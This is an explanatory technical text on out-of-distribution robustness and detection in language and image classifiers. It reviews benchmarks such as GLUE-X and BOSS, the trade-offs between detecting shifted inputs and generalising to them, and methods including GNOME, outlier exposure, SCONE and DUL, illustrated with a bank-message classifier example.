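| Model | ID accuracy | Accuracy on Scots | Gap | Predicted accuracy on Scots | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 78% | 17 points | 76% | +2 points |
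| B | 85% | 74% | 11 points | 68% | +6 points |

The bank should deploy model A, which gets more messages right in both dialects. But a researcher looking for a training method that makes models perform better on dialect should study model B, because it does much better on Scots than earlier models with the same ID accuracy.

The measure depends on an accurate trend. If none of the earlier classifiers had an ID accuracy above 90%, the prediction for model A is an extrapolation. The trend is also often a curve. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) point out in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* that the well-known straight lines appear only after a probit transformation, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. On the probit scale, the step from 95% to 97% is more than four times as large as the step from 60% to 62%.

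Effective robustness can also disappear during training. Teney and colleagues describe work by Andreassen and colleagues in which pre-trained models were above the trend early in fine-tuning but had returned to it by the end. A tester who measures only the finished model would miss this.

### GLUE-X and BOSS

Many generalisation tests use natural language inference (NLI), in which the model classifies whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). For example, the premise "The transfer arrived on Monday" entails "The transfer has arrived", contradicts "The transfer is still pending" and is neutral about "The transfer was for £50". Much of this research uses training data from two large NLI datasets. SNLI consists of pairs based on image captions, and MNLI covers ten genres of speech and writing.

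GLUE-X extended GLUE, a set of language tasks, with 15 OOD datasets for eight tasks, including NLI, sentiment and paraphrase. For example, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on SST-2 film reviews and tested them on reviews from IMDB, Yelp, Amazon and Flipkart. Across 19 fine-tuned models, the average score was about 20% lower on OOD tests than on ID tests. The score of the best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6, while human scores fell only from 87.1 to 80.1.

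These averages combine very different results across tasks. ELECTRA-large was more accurate than people on the shifted reviews (94.7% against 92.4%), but people outperformed every model on five of the eight tasks. GPT-3.5, given only one example per label in its prompt, averaged 78.4 on the ID tests and 66.9 on the OOD tests, though it may have been trained on some of the test items.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP* that researchers had been choosing OOD datasets by popularity, and that many of the resulting shifts were too mild. For example, SST and IMDB were often paired, although both contain film reviews. Their benchmark, BOSS, has one ID dataset and three OOD datasets for each of five tasks: sentiment analysis, toxic comment detection, NLI, named entity recognition and extractive question answering.

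For sentiment, they began with seven candidate datasets. They chose Amazon reviews as the ID set because it was large and covered 29 kinds of product. They then computed an average embedding for each dataset to see which ones were similar, and fine-tuned a T5-large model on the Amazon reviews to see where it failed:

| Test data | Accuracy of T5-large | Place in BOSS |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 90.9% | ID |
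| DSC (product reviews) | 95.6% | Left out |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 92.7% | Left out |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 89.3% | Left out |
| SST (film reviews) | 75.2% | OOD |
| SemEval (tweets) | 49.9% | OOD |
| DynaSent (includes sentences people wrote to fool a model) | 47.4% | OOD |

Scores on DSC and IMDB are high partly because those two datasets have only positive and negative reviews, whereas the others also have neutral ones, which are harder to classify. Yuan and colleagues allowed only one dataset per source of text and preferred those that caused the largest drops. This makes BOSS a demanding test, but it also means that the average drop on BOSS overstates the drop that a typical change of source would cause.

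Yuan and colleagues tried five methods meant to improve robustness, and none consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning. They also compared a small fine-tuned model with larger models that received only instructions or a few examples. GPT-3.5, given only instructions, was less accurate than the fine-tuned model on Amazon reviews (85.6% against 90.9%) but far more accurate on DynaSent (74.5% against 47.4%).

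Yuan and colleagues conclude that large models with examples in the prompt are the better choice for OOD inputs, but their results for GPT-3.5 are more mixed. Given only instructions, it beat the fine-tuned model on eight of the 15 OOD datasets and lost on seven, including all three that involve finding names. The comparison is also uneven because GPT-3.5 was not fine-tuned on Amazon reviews, so there was no special reason to expect it to do better on them than on tweets. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear which datasets were OOD for the large models.

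Adding a few examples to the prompt can raise ID accuracy but lower OOD accuracy. When LLaMA-7B received examples from Civil Comments, a collection of toxic and harmless comments, its accuracy on other comments from that collection rose from 67.7% to 89.7%. Its accuracy on AdvCivil, which contains comments altered to fool a classifier, fell from 43.7% to 20.2%.

Some of these datasets are still useful for testing newer models. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested Llama 3.1 and Mistral models on several NLI datasets, including MNLI and two adversarial ones, HANS and ANLI. HANS contains pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong label. For example, "The clerk near the manager resigned" does not entail "The manager resigned". ANLI contains hypotheses that people wrote to fool existing models. It was still difficult for the largest model tested, which has 405 billion parameters, and all three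 datasets still separated better models from worse ones.

Some of the remaining errors may reflect disagreement among people, since a model can be marked wrong for giving a reasonable minority answer. *Lost in Inference* also used ChaosNLI, which has labels from 100 people for each of more than 4,500 items. The newer models' probabilities for the three labels matched the distribution of human answers more closely than older models' did, but less closely than one group of people's answers matched another's.

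Researchers also still use the old training sets. *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?* (2026) studies small models trained to imitate larger ones. It uses MNLI for training and HANS and SNLI for testing. For sentiment, it uses SST-2 for training and tweets, product reviews, business reviews and financial news for testing. Using the old datasets makes new results easier to compare with earlier ones, but they are so widely used that they may well have been in the models' pre-training data.

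### Whether one OOD result predicts another

A good result on one shifted dataset would be more useful if it predicted good results on others. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, tested this with two families of open models, OPT (four sizes from 2.7 to 30 billion parameters) and OLMo2 (7, 13 and 32 billion). They fine-tuned each model on either MNLI or SNLI, then tested it on seven OOD datasets, including whichever of the two it wasn't fine-tuned on.

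Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 32, 64 or 128 examples using LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. The model read the premise, then the hypothesis as a question, and had to answer "Yes" for entailment or "No" otherwise. They removed neutral pairs because datasets treat them differently, so guessing gives 50% accuracy, compared with 33% on a test with three labels. They repeated each run three times and reported the version with the highest in-distribution accuracy.

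The table shows the largest model in each family after fine-tuning on 128 SNLI examples.

| Test set | What it contains | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | Pairs based on image captions | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | Ten genres of speech and writing | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | Science exam questions | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | General entailment | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | Pairs whose shared words mislead | 58.8% | 66.7% |
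| ANLI | Hypotheses written to fool models | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | Questions about what a pronoun refers to | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | Pairs with almost the same words in a different order | 49.7% | 69.6% |

If the researchers had tested only on MNLI, they might have concluded that OPT generalises slightly better than OLMo2, whereas PAWS alone would have led them to conclude that OPT had learned nothing useful and OLMo2 a good deal. An example of a PAWS-style pair is "I sent money from Leeds to York" and "I sent money from York to Leeds". A model that mainly checks for shared words can do well on many ordinary pairs but will answer "Yes" when asked whether these two sentences mean the same thing.

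Across the seven OOD sets, OPT has an average accuracy of 63.9% and a worst-case accuracy of 49.7%, while OLMo2 has an average of 70.2% and a worst case of 60.7%. OLMo2 scores higher on both measures, but OPT would be the better choice for science questions, where it scores 16 points higher.

Some of these comparisons are less certain than the table suggests because results can vary widely between runs. When OLMo2 32B learned from MNLI instead, its accuracy on SNLI was 81.8%, with a spread of ±24.8 points over three runs. OPT's OOD accuracy also rose and fell unpredictably during fine-tuning, while OLMo2's was steadier. Results from one run at one stopping point can therefore be misleading.

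The OOD scores often rose and fell together during a run. That alone reveals little, since a model that is getting better at the task in general will tend to improve on every test set. Boglioni and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure whether two OOD scores still move together after removing the part that ID accuracy predicts. The calculation has four steps:

1. Save several versions of the model during fine-tuning, called checkpoints, and measure the ID accuracy and every OOD accuracy at each one.
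2. For each OOD set, fit a curve that predicts its accuracy from the ID accuracy.
3. Subtract the predicted accuracy from the actual accuracy at each checkpoint. The difference is the residual.
4. Calculate the ordinary correlation between the residuals of two OOD sets.

In this invented example with four checkpoints, the fitted curves are straight lines:

| ID accuracy | Set A: actual | Set A: predicted | Set A: residual | Set B: actual | Set B: predicted | Set B: residual |
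|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 51 | 52 | −1 |
| 70 | 58 | 60 | −2 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 80 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 57 | 56 | +1 |
| 90 | 72 | 70 | +2 | 57 | 58 | −1 |

Whenever the model does better on set A than its ID accuracy predicts, it does worse on set B than predicted, and the partial correlation between the two accuracies, controlling for ID accuracy, is −1. The actual accuracies have a correlation of 0.72, which could mislead a tester into thinking that generalising to A goes with generalising to B. The difference between actual and predicted accuracy is a form of effective robustness, but the prediction uses a trend fitted to the same model's checkpoints instead of to other models.

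Boglioni and colleagues found no stable pattern in the partial correlations between test sets. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. The correlations did not become consistently stronger in larger models, and training on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference overall. They conclude that researchers should test on several OOD datasets before claiming how well a model generalises.

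That advice is sound, but noise may explain part of the irregularity. OPT 30B was close to guessing on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, and when a model is guessing, its residuals and their correlations are mostly random. Partial correlations within a run are also narrower than what a buyer usually needs. A bank choosing between two finished models wants to know whether the one that does better on typos will also do better on Scots, and some of that advantage may come from the general ability that a partial correlation removes.

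The experiment covers only NLI, models of up to 32 billion parameters and small amounts of fine-tuning data. Boglioni and colleagues also checked whether the models had seen the test sets in pre-training, but most results were inconclusive. Even so, OPT scored 86.0% on MNLI and 49.7% on PAWS, which shows that one OOD result can be a poor guide to another.

### Moving further from the training data

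Another approach is to arrange test items by their distance from the training data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*Rethinking RL Evaluation*, 2025) did this with models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They pooled 44,785 problems from four benchmarks, three on mathematics and one on healthcare, and used embeddings to group similar problems. They then trained a model on the 2,000 problems closest to the centre of one group.

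They sorted the remaining problems into five bins by distance from that centre and took 80 from each as a test set. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained or lost compared with the same model before this training.

| Model | Nearest bin | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest bin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

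Both models improved on nearby problems and got worse on the most distant ones. In the farthest bin, the smaller model lost only three problems and the larger one two, so those losses could be due to chance. The steady decline across five bins in both models is better evidence. If this pattern holds up, the bank's fine-tuned classifier could improve on every message like the training data while getting worse on unusual ones.

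Anyone who copies this design should check what each bin contains. Distance between embeddings can reflect a change of subject, wording or difficulty, and a different embedding model might sort the problems differently. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the bin boundaries depend on their tools. Comparing each model with its own earlier version helps, because a bin full of hard problems would lower both versions' scores.

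Average scores can hide differences in how models generalise across difficulty levels. One study trained five versions of a model, each on a different level of the MATH benchmark, and tested every version on all five levels. The average scores were nearly identical, but the versions differed considerably on the hardest problems. Training on hard problems helped with easy ones more than training on easy problems helped with hard ones.

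Chen and colleagues also argue that a good score on test items kept out of training is no longer strong evidence of generalisation. The 7B model scored 74.0% on the MATH test problems whether it had reinforcement learning on the training problems or on the test problems themselves. They attribute the equal scores to the similarity of the two sets of problems.

The training method may be just as important. When the model was instead fine-tuned on written solutions to the training problems, it scored 42.0% on the test, compared with 64.2% after fine-tuning on the test problems. Both experiments used the same training and test problems, so the similarity between the two sets cannot fully explain the earlier result. Reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers may be a poor way to make a model memorise a test.

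### Changing the rules of a problem

Chen and colleagues also tested models on mathematics problems with altered rules. They used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the rule each problem depended on and replace it with a false one stated in the question. In one case, the new rule put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 would equal 20 instead of 14. An answer counted as correct only if it followed the new rule.

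The 7B model's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on altered ones, and the 3B model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. In the case with a changed order of operations, the model ignored the new rule and used the normal one. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty questions can explain only a small part of the drop.

The 7B model still followed the new rule correctly on two problems in five, so the result does not show that the models only recite what they have memorised, as Chen and colleagues suggest they do. Only some of the ordinary problems had altered versions, so the two test sets may also differ in difficulty. There is also no human score to compare the drop with.

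Both models are small by 2026 standards, and a current frontier model might lose much less. Changing the rules also tests something different from changing the dialect. The Glasgow customer makes a familiar request in unfamiliar words, while a new order of operations changes the correct answer to a problem even though its wording is familiar.

### ID accuracy as a proxy for OOD accuracy

Collecting and labelling shifted data is expensive, so testers would like to use ID accuracy as a guide to OOD accuracy, and often they can. Teney and colleagues review several large studies, mostly on images but also on text, in which models with higher ID accuracy usually had higher OOD accuracy too. Yang and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between the two on most GLUE-X tasks, but it was very weak for paraphrases of questions and reversed on MRPC, a paraphrase dataset drawn from news. They suggest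 the small number of test items may have caused the reversal.

Yuan and colleagues studied the relation by varying the size of the model, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of parameters that training could change. They found four patterns in BOSS:

| Pattern as ID accuracy rises | Where it appeared |
|---|---|
| OOD accuracy rises steadily, but more slowly | Sentiment, finding names and most tests of toxic comments |
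| OOD accuracy rises slowly, then quickly | Answering questions from a passage |
| OOD accuracy falls, then rises | Mainly NLI, for example from MNLI to ANLI |
| OOD accuracy falls throughout | From Civil Comments to AdvCivil |

They attribute the last three patterns to models learning shortcuts. In NLI training data, a hypothesis that shares many words with its premise is often an entailment. A model that relies on this overlap gains in-distribution accuracy but does worse on pairs designed so that the shortcut fails. With more training or a larger model, it may learn the task properly and recover. The evidence for this from ANLI is fairly weak, because accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%, and guessing gives 33%.

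Teney and colleagues show with a simple mathematical model how a shortcut can move the two accuracies in opposite directions. In a reduced version of it, the correct output y depends on a reliable feature x, and a second feature z is a noisy copy of y:

y = x + ε,

z = y + αη.

Here ε and η are independent random noise with a variance of 1, and α sets how noisy the copy is. Suppose α is 0.5 in the ID data and 3 in the OOD data. A model that predicts y from x alone has an average squared error of 1 in both. The model with the lowest ID error uses both features and predicts 0.2x + 0.8z. Its average squared error is

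0.2² + 0.8²α²,

which is 0.2 on the ID data and 5.8 on the OOD data. Learning to use z has made the model five times better by the ID measure and almost six times worse by the OOD one. More training data from the same source would not help, because z really is a good guide there.

The bank's classifier could learn such a shortcut from the word "yesterday" if the word appeared in the training file almost entirely in complaints about late transfers. If customers at another branch often wrote "Cancel the transfer I made yesterday", the classifier would then send their requests to the wrong team.

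Teney and colleagues found such reversals in real data too. Their main example is Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images for testing tumour detection, in which the test images come from a different hospital. They retrained the last layer of each of ten pre-trained image classifiers many times, varying the random starting point and making between one and ten passes through the data. They also trained thousands of versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. For many of the classifiers, OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy continued to rise.

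The reversal disappeared when the researchers plotted only the models that had trained for ten passes, with all ten classifiers on one graph. The ID accuracies were almost the same and the OOD accuracies varied widely, with no sign of a trade-off. They argue that earlier studies missed reversals because of how they selected models. If a study keeps only the version of each model with the best ID accuracy, it cannot show whether another version would have done better on shifted data.

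They found inverse relations between ID and OOD performance, to some extent, on four of five further datasets, including one where a model sorts research papers by subject and is tested on more recent papers than it was trained on. Some of the clearest evidence for text comes from earlier work they reviewed. In one NLI study, methods that raised ID accuracy lowered OOD accuracy on three benchmarks, though the same researchers found the usual positive relation in question answering. In another study, copies of BERT, an older language model, that differed only in their random starting points had similar accuracy on MNLI but very different accuracy on HANS.

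Teney and colleagues do not estimate how common reversals are, and they chose some of their methods to make reversals easier to see. The positive relation is still a reasonable first guess when the shift is mild. It is least reliable when the training data contain a shortcut that fails on the new data, and a tester usually needs some labelled examples of the new data to tell whether this is the case.

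They recommend tracking performance on several distributions while developing a model. The bank could use a small set of labelled messages from one unfamiliar dialect to choose between versions of its classifier, and keep a second dialect for the final test. If it always chose the version with the highest accuracy on standard English, it might discard the one that classifies the Glasgow customer's messages most accurately.

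## Why success at one can come with failure at the other

A classifier that labels requests in Scots correctly can still be useless for detecting Scots. Suppose the bank's classifier produces an embedding that records what the customer wants but not how they word it. The Glasgow customer's request then has the same embedding as the same request in standard English, so the classifier gives both the same correct label. Any OOD score calculated from that embedding is also the same for both, so no threshold can separate them.

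Let h(x) be the embedding of message x, and let the score be s(x) = g(h(x)) for some function g. If h(x) has the same distribution on Scots messages as on ID messages, then so does s(x). A random Scots message is then as likely to score above a random ID message as below it, so the AUROC is 0.5. This is true for every g, so MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance all fail. The argument assumes that both sets contain the same mix of intents. If Scots customers cancelled more transfers, a score might separate the sets a little by detecting cancellations rather than dialect.

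*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* derives a similar result for a classifier's confidence. If the background features of a text are independent of its label and of its semantic features, they cancel out of the label's probability:

p(y | x) ∝ p(semantic features | y) p(y).

The researchers then ran tests on real text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset and tested it on another for the same task, using MSP for detection. They also tried detection using perplexity from a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on the same ID texts. The table shows five of their twelve dataset pairs.

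| ID data | OOD data | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | MSP AUROC | Perplexity AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 93.8% | 94.4% | 0.575 | 0.987 |
| SST-2 | IMDB | 93.8% | 92.0% | 0.662 | 0.979 |
| MNLI | SNLI | 84.8% | 80.4% | 0.561 | 0.757 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.2% | 88.9% | 0.859 | 0.989 |
| SNLI | RTE | 90.1% | 67.5% | 0.787 | 0.946 |

MSP detected the shift better when the classifier lost more accuracy. Its AUROC was at least 0.756 in the five pairs where accuracy fell by more than six points, and at most 0.671 in the other seven. The paper's explanation is that a well-calibrated model is also confident about the OOD inputs it labels correctly. This is a problem for an operator who wants to know that the source of the texts has changed, but not for one who only wants warning of likely errors.

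However, an AUROC near 0.5 does not prove that a model generalises. On HANS, the set of sentence pairs whose shared words are misleading, MSP had an AUROC of 0.550. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence, because a model that has learned to rely on shared words will assign high confidence to its wrong answers. Distinguishing this case from the Yelp one requires measuring accuracy.

### Finding the style elsewhere in the model

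The argument applies only to scores computed from h(x). A language model produces an embedding at every layer, and some earlier ones may still contain information about style that the final one lacks. The operator can also use a second model, as the perplexity results show.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features*, studied how fine-tuning removes this information. They used SST-2 film reviews as ID and IMDB film reviews as OOD, and computed Mahalanobis distances from RoBERTa's embeddings. At the threshold that accepted 95% of ID reviews, 0.01% of OOD reviews were accepted as ID before fine-tuning and 91.28% after. Uppaal and colleagues found a similar rise with the datasets swapped, from 0.4% to 61.8%.

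Chen and colleagues tested what the embeddings had lost by using probes, small classifiers trained to predict one property of a text from its embedding. One probe estimated the text's length, which strongly indicates the source because SST-2 reviews average 19 tokens and IMDB reviews 230. As fine-tuning continued, accuracy on SST-2 rose while the probes' accuracy and the detector's AUROC fell. In the earlier table, the same base model fine-tuned on SST-2 lost less than two points of accuracy on IMDB. Fine-tuning can therefore produce a classifier that generalises well between the two sources even though its embeddings barely distinguish them.

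For unfamiliar classes, fine-tuning helped, as it had with Uppaal and colleagues' news headlines. Averaged over four datasets, the share of texts from withheld classes that the detector accepted fell from 71% to 34%. Chen and colleagues therefore combined the two models in a score called GNOME. For each model, it takes the Mahalanobis distance d(x), subtracts the mean distance μ of held-out ID texts and divides by their standard deviation σ. It then averages the results:

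s(x) = ½ [(d_frozen(x) − μ_frozen)/σ_frozen + (d_tuned(x) − μ_tuned)/σ_tuned].

GNOME accepted 0.04% of the IMDB reviews. Across eight tests covering both kinds of shift, it accepted 36.5% of OOD texts on average, compared with 50.3% for the frozen model and 57.4% for the fine-tuned one. It leaves the classifier unchanged, so improving detection does not reduce its accuracy. The conflict is unavoidable only when both tasks have to use the same signal.

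A second signal does not always help enough. When the ID texts were comments from Jigsaw, a dataset used to study toxic language, even the frozen model accepted 74% of comments from Twitter. Averaging the two models' scores also hides which kind of shift has occurred. Suppose the Glasgow message scores 5 standard deviations from the mean on the frozen model and 0 on the fine-tuned one, while the balance question scores 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but the bank wants to answer the first and flag the second, so it would do better to keep the two scores separate.

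Other detectors also use information besides the final output. The layer-tracking method in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* needs neither sample outliers nor labels for the in-distribution texts. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work that uses LoRA's added parameters for detection before merging them into the model. Switching these parameters off recovers the frozen model without storing a second copy.

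The layers of image classifiers can differ in this way too. In *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) measured how tightly each layer of a network bunched the embeddings of each class around a single point. Tighter bunching went with better detection (a correlation of 0.77) but worse generalisation (−0.60). Generalisation here means training a new classifier on the embeddings to recognise new classes, which is a different task from coping with a new style. To improve both, they spread the embeddings out in an earlier part of the network, which they use for generalisation, and bunch them in a later part, which they use for detection.

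### Distance and uncertainty as substitutes

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that most detectors built on a classifier measure either how far an input's embedding lies from the training embeddings or how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures whether the input comes from a different distribution.

An OOD input can have an embedding much like those of in-distribution inputs. The researchers trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had not required it to tell dogs from cats, so their embeddings largely overlapped, and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537). Even when the embeddings contain a useful difference, a detector may miss it. On larger classifiers, using OOD images to select the most informative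 directions raised the AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one OOD dataset worked poorly for others, and an operator does not know in advance which OOD inputs will arrive.

Uncertainty is an unreliable sign that an input is OOD, because a classifier can be unsure about ID inputs and confident about OOD ones. A photograph of several objects may fit several labels, so a classifier is unsure about it even though it is ID. Classifiers trained on photographs of objects were as confident about images of striped textures, which are OOD, as about ordinary ID images. In the bank example, "Cancel my transfer, or at least find out where it is" is ID but fits two labels. "Cancel my card" is OOD, but a classifier that has learned to rely on the word "cancel" may be very confident in its answer.

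In a language example, Li and colleagues tested four uncertainty scores on BART, an older language model, fine-tuned on MNLI, with SNLI as the OOD data. FPR95, here the share of OOD items accepted when 95% of in-distribution items are accepted, was between 0.950 and 0.957. Random scores would get 0.95, so the detectors were no better than guessing.

This is a complete failure of detection. But SNLI uses image captions for the same task as MNLI, with the same labels. A model that labels SNLI sentences correctly has generalised, and an operator who wants answers would not want it to reject them. RoBERTa lost only 4.4 points of accuracy on this pair, and OPT 30B kept 86% accuracy in the opposite direction, on a two-label version. Someone who read only the FPR95 might think the model unfit for image captions.

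The second OOD dataset, QNLI, pairs questions with sentences from Wikipedia. MNLI's labels fit these pairs much less well, because a question does not make a claim that a sentence could entail or contradict. The four scores still accepted between 83% and 88% of the pairs. This failure is more serious because the model has no suitable label to give them.

Li and colleagues also argue that modelling the ID data better does not necessarily improve detection. In their example, ID and OOD values follow normal distributions with means of 0 and 2 respectively, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the ID data perfectly gives −2 and 2 the same probability, although 2 is far more likely to be OOD. Using the model's probabilities to detect OOD values gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Ranking the values from lowest to highest gives 0.92, but this requires knowing that OOD values tend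 to be higher.

The distinction between being unusual, being uncertain and being OOD is sound. The conclusion that standard detectors have no easy fix is less well supported for language, because the evidence there comes from one model and only from uncertainty scores. Distances from a frozen RoBERTa, by contrast, separated many pairs of text datasets almost perfectly. Li and colleagues advise deciding first whether the aim is detection or generalisation. Designers try to keep a model's predictions the same when only the style changes, so Li and colleagues describe using those predictions to detect a change of style as "directly at odds" with good design.

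### The cost of training on outliers

The conflict can become worse when developers train a model specifically to detect. In outlier exposure, they add sample outliers to the training data and teach the model to be unsure about them. The loss has two parts:

L = E_ID[CE(f(x), y)] + α E_out[CE(f(x′), u)].

CE is cross-entropy, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from a target. The target is the correct label y for an ID input x and u for an outlier x′, where u gives every label the same probability (one third each for the bank's three labels). The weight α sets how much the second part matters.

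Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with and without outlier exposure (α = 0.5). The outliers were photographs from other classes. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of unknown classes, but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. They then measured accuracy on familiar classes under covariate shift, using two other photograph collections and versions of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and noise. Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by over 10% across these tests.

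The likely reason is that a model trained to be unsure about some outliers also becomes less sure about other unfamiliar inputs, including blurred pictures of cats. If a bank used balance questions as outliers, its classifier might become less certain about transfer requests in Scots.

### The sensitive-robust dilemma

Zhang and colleagues try to prove that this conflict is built into the training objective, and call it the "sensitive-robust dilemma". A detector has to be sensitive to unknown classes, while a classifier has to be robust to changes of style. Their theorem in *The Best of Both Worlds* sets a minimum for the classifier's loss on covariate-shifted data:

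G ≥ C − √2 · √(D − log K) − 2d.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G | The classifier's average cross-entropy loss on covariate-shifted inputs |
| D | The detection loss: the average cross-entropy between equal probabilities and the classifier's predictions on inputs from unknown classes |
| K | The number of labels; D reaches its minimum, log K, when every label gets the same probability |
| d | A measure of how different the two kinds of OOD data are for this family of classifiers |
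| C | A constant that depends on the family of classifiers and the two distributions |

Any two classifiers from the family differ in their predictions by some average amount on the covariate-shifted data, and by some average amount on the unknown classes. The quantity d is the largest value, over all pairs of classifiers, of the first amount minus the second.

Better detection training brings D closer to log K, so the amount subtracted in the theorem shrinks and the minimum for G rises. If C is 1.5, d is 0.1 and D exceeds log K by 0.5, the minimum for G is 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.3. If training reduces the excess to 0.02, the minimum becomes 1.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.1. With three labels, a classifier that gives each label a probability of one third has about the same loss.

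The result depends on d being small. If d were 0.6, the two minimums would be −0.7 and 0.1. Cross-entropy is never negative, so the first minimum would rule out no values and the second almost none. Zhang and colleagues defend the assumption that d is small by arguing that unknown classes are extremely varied, and that the hard part of detection is catching the ones that resemble familiar data. The assumption is reasonable for the balance question, which shares much of its vocabulary with the transfer messages, but less so for a question about astronauts.

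Large neural networks may also have a large d, because a flexible family of classifiers probably includes two that agree on every balance question but disagree on every message in Scots. The theorem concerns loss rather than accuracy, and the two can differ. A classifier that gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each has a high loss but still picks the correct label. The theorem therefore shows how a conflict could arise, but it cannot be used to predict how much accuracy a particular model will lose.

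The experiments provide more direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, using photographs from ImageNet as outliers. They measured accuracy on test images with added random noise, and averaged FPR95 over six datasets of unknown classes. Energy training, shown in the last row, teaches the model to give outliers a higher energy score than in-distribution images.

| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
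|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, MSP score | 96.11% | 87.35% | 41.96% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.04% | 72.57% | 6.63% |
| Energy training | 96.10% | 79.03% | 3.61% |

Accuracy on clean images hardly changed, so a developer who checked only ID accuracy and FPR95 would see a large improvement in detection and miss the drop in generalisation.

The researchers also varied the weight on the detection loss. For outlier exposure, a very small weight reduced FPR95 from 35% to 8% and raised the error rate on noisy images from 9.6% to 13.6%. Making the weight a thousand times larger reduced FPR95 only slightly further, to 5.6%, but raised the error rate to 18.5%. With energy training, the smallest weight reduced FPR95 from 21% to 15% without reducing accuracy.

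On ImageNet-200, a harder dataset with 200 classes, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 0.09 points, but it also improved detection much less, reducing FPR95 from 58% to 54%. The loss of accuracy evidently depends on the data and on how strongly the training changes the model.

### SCONE and decoupled uncertainty learning

An earlier method, SCONE, is a compromise between detection and generalisation. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) starts from the unlabelled inputs that a deployed system receives, called wild data. These include ID inputs, covariate-shifted inputs from familiar classes, and inputs from unknown classes. An existing method, WOODS, trains a detector to reject as much of this mixture as possible while still accepting nearly all the labelled ID data. This pushes the detector's boundary close to the ID data, so it rejects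 many covariate-shifted inputs that it should accept.

SCONE requires ID inputs to have an energy score below a negative number η, which places them well inside the boundary. Covariate-shifted inputs that resemble ID inputs then tend to move inside as well, and the classifier becomes more confident about their correct labels. Bai and colleagues tested several values of η on CIFAR-10, with noisy CIFAR-10 images as the covariate shift and photographs of house numbers as the unknown class.

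| η | Accuracy on noisy images | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (same as WOODS) | 52.76% | 2.11% |
| −2 | 58.47% | 3.19% |
| −10 | 84.69% | 10.86% |
| −20 | 84.57% | 19.04% |

Lowering η from 0 to −10 raised accuracy by 32 points but made the detector miss about five times as many unknown images. Lowering it further worsened detection without improving accuracy. Ordinary training without wild data reached 75.05% accuracy, so a large part of SCONE's gain is recovery of accuracy lost under WOODS. The rest probably comes from training on the same kind of noise used in the test, which makes this test easier than one with an unforeseen shift.

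Ordinary outlier exposure did even worse when Bai and colleagues used the whole mixture of wild data as outliers. Accuracy on noisy images fell to 37.61%, because the mixture contained noisy pictures of familiar classes and the training taught the model to be unsure about them. The bank would make the same mistake if it used a log of unusual messages as outliers without first removing the transfer requests in Scots.

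Zhang and colleagues argue that a compromise is unnecessary. Their method, decoupled uncertainty learning (DUL), separates uncertainty about the label from uncertainty about whether the input is familiar. The classifier gives each label a positive number αₖ, and the probability of a label is its number divided by the total. The first of the bank's three labels has a probability of 0.8 whether the numbers are 80, 10 and 10 or 8, 1 and 1, but the total is much smaller in the second case. The numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of label probabilities. For the same average, a smaller total means a wider spread, and DUL uses this spread as its OOD score.

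To apply DUL, developers fine-tune a trained classifier to increase the spread on sample outliers, while penalising any change in the label probabilities. An outlier can then look unfamiliar without making the model less decisive about which label fits best. On CIFAR-10, DUL kept the accuracy of ordinary training (88.01% on noisy images) and removed most of its detection errors (FPR95 was 5.89%), although energy training still detected slightly more unknown images.

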